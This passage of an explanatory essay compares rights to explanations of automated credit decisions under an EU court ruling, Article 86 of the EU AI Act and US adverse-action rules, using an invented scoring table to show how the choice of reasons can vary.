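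For profiling like CK's, the court says that the national court could find an explanation transparent and intelligible enough if it tells the person how far different data would have changed the result. Such an explanation describes effects and is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed. But effects don't always reveal the procedure, as with the two programs that flag incomplete files.

The ruling seems to require a short, true account of how the company turned the person's data into the result, which is more than a statement of an effect but less than a full mechanism. The phrase "actually applied" excludes explanations that are merely plausible. For example, if a model's explanation is that it added two numbers by carrying the one, but it used another method, the explanation does not describe the procedure it applied. The court also required Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had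 obtained the actual result if the national court confirmed that this result differed from the one the company had sent CK.

Information about effects explains some systems better than others. In the simple score for income and years in a job, applicants who are told that each extra £1,000 adds one point and each extra year adds four have in effect been told the procedure. With a neural network, the same £1,000 may help one applicant and harm another, so a few examples reveal little about the principles. A lender that doesn't understand its own network could still provide accurate counterfactuals. Under the ruling, national courts decide whether those counterfactuals would be enough in a particular case.

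A company can't refuse to explain a decision just because its method is a trade secret. It has to show the information it claims is secret to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not exclude the right to an explanation in all cases involving trade secrets.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, gives people a separate right to an explanation. The article, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, applies when an organisation makes a decision using the output of certain high-risk AI systems, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and that person thinks it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role in the decision-making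 procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*.

Unlike the GDPR provision, the right doesn't require the decision to be purely automated, so it can also cover a loan officer's refusal of an application after looking at an AI system's score. But the article's wording concerns the system's role in the decision, not how the system works. A lender might comply by explaining that the score counted against the applicant and that the officer also considered the size of the loan, without saying how the model calculated the score.

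It is less clear when the right takes effect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the original date as 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that in 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment and credit until 2 December 2027. But according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), the proposed delay covered only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. If the final amendments kept that scope, Article 86 has applied since August 2026.

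Applicants may have trouble using the Article 86 right to an explanation before December 2027. The right applies only to high-risk systems, and the proposal postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, which are in the first section of Chapter III. A lender could argue that no system falls under Article 86 until those rules apply.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

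American lenders must give, or offer to give, the specific reasons for refusing a consumer's credit application. The CFPB explained, in guidance it later withdrew, that these notices help people understand the decision, improve their credit and correct lenders' mistakes, and help prevent discrimination.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official commentary on the duty to give reasons, says they must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of a car. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes the regulation's warning that citing internal policies or a failure to reach the qualifying score isn't enough. A lender also can't tick the nearest reason on a standard form if it isn't the true one.

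However, the lender doesn't have to explain in what way a factor counted against the applicant. According to the commentary, a lender may simply give "length of residence" as a reason instead of "too short a period of residence". The applicant learns which factor counted but not the size or even the direction of its effect, which is less than a counterfactual explanation provides.

Lenders that use a scoring system also have some choice about which reasons to give. The commentary suggests finding the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below average, and allows the lender to take the average either from applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark or from all applicants. In this invented example, the choice matters:

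| Factor | Applicant's points | Average near the pass mark | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 22 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 12 | 11 |
| Debts | 15 | 20 | 23 |

Compared with applicants near the pass mark, this applicant falls short by 7 points on residence, 5 on debts and 2 on income. Compared with all applicants, the same person falls short by 10 points on income, 8 on debts and 6 on residence. A lender that reported the two largest shortfalls as its reasons would name residence and debts under the first comparison, and income and debts under the second.

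Both methods assume that each factor has its own points, but factors in a neural network don't. A lender that uses a neural network needs another way to rank the factors, such as feature attribution, and the ranking will depend on how that method fills in missing features. The commentary allows other methods if they produce substantially similar results, but a neural network may have no factor scores to compare those results with.

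The CFPB issued guidance in 2022 on refusals that involve complex algorithms, and more in 2023 on the proper use of the sample forms. It withdrew both on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. The withdrawal didn't repeal the regulation or the commentary, so lenders that use AI must still give specific and accurate reasons.

Even a lender that doesn't understand its model could give the refused mortgage applicant far more information than the American rules require. It could show the applicant the data it used, so they can correct mistakes. It could also offer several counterfactuals, including some with changes the applicant could actually make, and warn that changing one thing in real life may change others. If the postcode affected the decision, the lender should say so. But the applicant can't tell from this whether the model used the postcode as a stand-in for race,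 and the lender may not know either. Finding out requires access to the model and to many other people's applications, so it makes more sense to give the job to an auditor than to the applicant.
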